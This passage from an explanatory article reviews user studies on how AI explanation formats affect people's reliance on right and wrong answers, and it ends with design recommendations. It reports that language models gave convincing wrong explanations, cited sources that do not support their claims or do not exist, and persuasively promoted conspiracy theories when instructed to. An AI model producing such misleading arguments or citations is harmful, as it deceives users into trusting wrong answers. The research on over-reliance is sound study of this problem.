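The one-sided explanation can't have told people how the model reached its answer. DeepSeek-V3 wrote it without seeing R1's reasoning, and would have written one for a different answer just as readily. The trace did come from the model that gave the answer, but people rated it the least helpful, perhaps partly because traces are hard to read. In the paper's example, R1 reaches option A, rechecks a condition, and ends by working out how to format the answer. The one-sided explanation for the same problem is laid out like a tidy textbook solution.

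Helpfulness ratings were a better sign of accurate judgment for dual explanations than for traces. Participants judged answers less accurately when they called the trace helpful. With dual explanations, they were right 64% of the time when they called the explanation helpful and 51% when they didn't. This may be because people found a dual explanation helpful when one side was clearly stronger. The difference could also be due to chance, since it comes from comparing about 139 judgments with 53.

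### Users who know the subject

Before seeing the AI's answer, participants said whether they knew the answer, might be able to solve the problem with more time, or couldn't solve it. Those who said they knew it gave their own answer first. The table shows how often each group then judged the AI's answer correctly. The numbers of judgments, in brackets, are inferred from the published percentages.

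| What participants saw | Knew the answer | Might solve it with more time | Could not solve it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 80.0% (35) | 47.4% (97) | 46.7% (60) |
| Reasoning summary | 79.2% (24) | 51.8% (83) | 57.0% (93) |
| Reasoning trace | 63.6% (11) | 61.7% (94) | 58.9% (95) |
| One-sided explanation | 76.9% (13) | 61.0% (105) | 51.2% (82) |
| Dual explanation | 61.5% (13) | 64.0% (89) | 56.7% (90) |

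Palod and colleagues suggest that summaries work well for people who know the answer and dual explanations for people who are unsure. The first column has too few judgments to support this, since a single one changes the trace's figure by nine points. But across all the kinds of explanation, people who said they knew the answer judged 75% of the AI's answers correctly, compared with 56% for everyone else. This 19-point gap is larger than any difference between the kinds of explanation.

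The groups also differed by chance before they saw any explanations. The answer-only group claimed to know 18% of the answers and the trace group 6%, which made the answer-only group look better than it should have. Excluding questions people claimed to know, accuracy was 47% with the answer alone, 55% with the summary, 57% with the one-sided explanation, and 60% with either the trace or the dual explanation. This is the study's best evidence that explanations help people who can't check an answer themselves, although it comes from dividing up the results afterwards.

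### Why a dual explanation isn't a contrast

An example in the appendix of Palod and colleagues' paper shows how much a dual explanation can differ from a contrastive one. The model had to choose the value of an integral from four options, and it correctly chose option A, π²/4 − 2.

The half of the dual explanation against this answer consists mostly of mistakes somebody could make, such as misjudging the symmetry of the function or forgetting a factor of one half. Another is calculating the integral of x sin x between 0 and π/2 as −1 instead of 1, which would lead to option B, π²/4 + 2. The model made none of these mistakes. Readers can learn from the list where a calculation like this can go wrong, but it gives them no reason to think that this one did.

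A contrastive explanation with option B as the foil might run as follows:

> The answer is A rather than B because the last step subtracts twice the integral of x sin x between 0 and π/2. That integral is 1, which gives −2. For B to be correct, the integral would have to be −1, but x sin x is never negative in this range.

A reader with some calculus can check this contrastive explanation, and it rules out B. But it doesn't help much if the correct answer is C, whereas a dual explanation at least prompts the reader to ask whether A is right. Dual explanations are therefore better suited to deciding whether to accept an answer, and contrastive ones to choosing between two candidates.

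The researchers told the model to give reasons against every answer, right or wrong. The presence of objections to an answer therefore doesn't show whether that answer is wrong, and readers have to judge how good the objections are. The objections to option A all have the form "if someone made a mistake, the answer would be wrong", which applies to any calculation.

### Fact-checking with arguments for both sides

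Palod and colleagues compare their dual explanations to a method from an earlier experiment. In *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*, Si, Goyal and colleagues (2023) asked 80 people to decide whether claims were true or false. Other people had written the claims, based on Wikipedia, to be as misleading as possible. Each participant judged 20 claims, half of them true, with one of five kinds of help (16 people per group).

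One group saw ten passages that a search program had retrieved from Wikipedia. Another saw a one-sided explanation that ChatGPT wrote from the same passages, giving a verdict and the reasons for it. These verdicts were right for 78% of the claims.

| Help | All claims | Claims ChatGPT judged correctly | Claims ChatGPT judged wrongly |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 59% | 61% | 49% |
| Retrieved passages | 73% | 79% | 54% |
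| One-sided explanation | 74% | 87% | 35% |

The table shows participants' accuracy. Overall, they were as accurate with the explanations as with the passages, and much faster, taking about 1 minute per claim instead of 2.5. But when ChatGPT was wrong (last column), people who read its explanation did worse than people who guessed. They spent about as long on these claims as on the others, so they don't seem to have noticed that anything was wrong. Some wrote that the explanation looked convincing because it quoted the passages, even though the quotations or the reasoning was wrong.

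Part of that drop may come from the verdict rather than the explanation. The group without help saw only the claim, so the experiment can't separate the effect of being told a wrong answer from the effect of reading reasons for it.

A fourth group read two explanations side by side, one arguing that the claim was true and the other that it was false. Si and colleagues call this format contrastive. It is closer to a contrast than the exam explanations are, because a true-or-false question has only one alternative, but neither explanation weighs the two answers against each other. The format significantly reduced overreliance on wrong explanations, but this group was no more accurate than the group that saw only the passages. The fifth group, which saw the passages together with a one-sided explanation, was also no more accurate than the passages-only group.

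The side-by-side format also withheld ChatGPT's verdict, so readers saw two arguments but had no recommendation to defer to. That alone could explain the drop in overreliance. In the exam experiment, people with dual explanations always saw the answer they had to judge, so the benefits in the two studies may have different causes.

Arguments on both sides help most when the argument for the wrong side is visibly weak. One true claim was that only one spacecraft has visited Neptune and that the planet has more than 13 moons. ChatGPT argued that Neptune's 14 known moons contradicted this claim, and that proposals for future missions showed that more than one spacecraft had been there. A careful reader would reject both points without knowing any astronomy.

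That version of ChatGPT was based on GPT-3.5, and newer models argue better for false claims. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) had 3,996 Americans talk with a language model about a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, and told the model to argue either for or against the theory. Across several frontier models, they found no consistent advantage for the truth. Participants rated the models that promoted a theory as more informative than the ones that debunked it.

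Participants in these conversations heard only one side, so the study doesn't test dual explanations. Arguments against the theories also produced more of the large changes in belief, and later corrections undid the effect of arguments for the theories. Still, the study gives reason to doubt that readers can tell which side is right by which one sounds better, so a dual explanation from a capable model needs to contain points that the reader can check.

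### Sources and contradictions

*Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025) provides better evidence on one-sided explanations, because the researchers compared each explanation with the answer alone and had 308 participants. Participants answered difficult factual questions with help from a fictional assistant called Theta. The researchers prepared Theta's responses with ChatGPT and Perplexity AI, so they could control whether the answer was right, whether it came with supporting details, and whether it linked to sources. Every participant saw all eight combinations.

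| Feature of the response | Reliance on right answers | Reliance on wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Explanation | Increased | Increased |
| Sources | Increased, but less than with an explanation | Decreased |
| Explanation that contradicts itself | – | Decreased |

The first row matches the exam experiment, where the one-sided explanation also made people more likely to accept an answer, whether it was right or wrong. The larger sample makes it reasonable to treat this as the usual effect of a one-sided explanation on people who can't easily check the answer.

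Sources moved both kinds of reliance in the right direction, as an explanation should. But a link helps only if the page behind it is relevant and accurate, and Kim and colleagues note that language models sometimes cite pages that don't support their statements or don't exist. They also cite a study in which people rarely clicked on source links. A user who treats links as a sign of quality without opening them could trust wrong answers more.

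The result on contradictions suggests that people read explanations critically when there is something to notice. When an explanation contained statements that couldn't all be true, people relied on the wrong answer less than when they saw no explanation. But only three of the twelve explanations for wrong answers contained a contradiction, and these arose by accident, so the three questions may have differed from the other nine in some other way.

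A developer could help users find contradictions by having the model answer the same question several times and showing where the answers disagree. Kim and colleagues recommend highlighting inconsistencies, after testing the idea with users. In their preliminary study, 16 people questioned ChatGPT and took inconsistency as a sign of unreliability. Users may not discover inconsistencies without help. Asking a follow-up question can reveal that a model will change its answer, but in the main experiment, people who saw an explanation or sources were less likely to want to ask one.

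### Twenty volunteers who did better with explanations

Wang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *LLM4Trust*, report a much more favourable result. They used data from Advogato, an online network where software developers rated one another's skills on four levels. Participants saw a diagram of these ratings and had to work out how highly one developer would rate another. Each of 20 volunteers answered 12 such questions with step-by-step reasoning from a language model (Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-V3 or Llama 4 Maverick) and the same 12 without it. The explanations improved accuracy by 29% and confidence by 25%. These are probably relative increases, not percentage points, because confidence was measured on a four-point scale.

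Wang and colleagues conclude that explanations help users make accurate and confident decisions. The paper doesn't report how many of the explained answers were right, so we can't tell whether explanations also help users spot mistakes. In the main experiment, the three models were right about 67% of the time on pairs of developers from the same network. If that rate also held for the 12 questions, about four of each model's answers were wrong.

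The researchers hid the model's final answer to encourage careful reading, but step-by-step reasoning usually makes the answer easy to guess. People who always adopted that answer would score about 67%, compared with 25% for guessing among the four levels. Accuracy would then rise even if nobody noticed a mistake. The increase in confidence is also hard to interpret without knowing whether people became more confident in wrong answers too.

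Everyone answered each question twice, so some of the improvement could also come from a second look if the explained version tended to come later. The volunteers were also new to this kind of problem, so the reasoning may have taught them a method, for example that trust along a chain of people is only as strong as its weakest link. That would be a real benefit for learning, but it is different from helping users decide whether to trust an answer.

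So this study is consistent with the others. In the fact-checking experiment, explanations also raised accuracy, from 59% to 74%, because ChatGPT was right more often than unaided people. People can gain from a model's explanations without being able to tell good ones from bad ones. The exam experiment removed this advantage by making half of the answers wrong.

### Choosing by the user's ability to check and the cost of a mistake

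For users who can't check an answer, the acceptance rates from the exam experiment narrow the choice to the trace and the dual explanation. The dual group accepted more right answers and fewer wrong ones than the answer-only and summary groups, and the trace group did better than the one-sided group in both respects. Which of the two to use depends on how harmful it is to accept a wrong answer and how often the system is right.

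| Share of the system's answers that are right | The dual explanation is better if accepting a wrong answer is worse than rejecting a right one by a factor of more than |
|---|---|
| 50% | 1 |
| 75% | 3 |
| 90% | 9 |
| 99% | 101 |

The factor is roughly the ratio of right answers to wrong ones. With a very reliable system, the doubts in a dual explanation mostly lead people to reject good answers. These figures are only a rough guide because they come from small groups and assume that acceptance rates stay the same as the system improves.

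Where a mistake would be serious, neither mode is good enough by itself. People given dual explanations still accepted 47% of the wrong answers. At their d-prime of 0.54, reducing this to 10% would have meant rejecting 77% of the right answers. A hospital or bank that can't tolerate that many errors needs somebody who can check the answer.

When users can check something, the priority is to give them what they need to check it. The recommendations below combine these results with Fok and Weld's argument about verifiability.

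| What the user can check | If accepting a wrong answer costs little | If accepting a wrong answer costs a lot |
|---|---|---|
| The answer, from their own knowledge | The answer, with the detail on request | The user's own answer first, then a direct explanation to locate any disagreement |
| The reasons, with some evidence | A direct explanation with sources | The evidence itself, before the system's verdict |
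| Neither | A direct explanation | A dual explanation, and a check by someone qualified |

The top right entry has the weakest support because it rests on the few judgments made by people who knew the answer. People also generally dislike receiving advice after they have decided. The table omits contrastive explanations because there is no good evidence that they help people catch mistakes.

Different parts of one recommendation can belong in different rows. The household can check the sum and the purchase price, so for those it needs the full table with sources. It can't check the running cost score of 8 until it has paid a few winters' bills, and a wrong choice would be expensive. The assistant could therefore add a dual explanation of that score alone, with an objection that the household can do something about:

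> The score of 8 may be right, since it matches the manufacturer's test results, but it may be too high because those tests assumed a better insulated house than yours. If the score were 7, the pellet boiler would rank higher, so it's worth having an installer estimate your heat loss before you decide.
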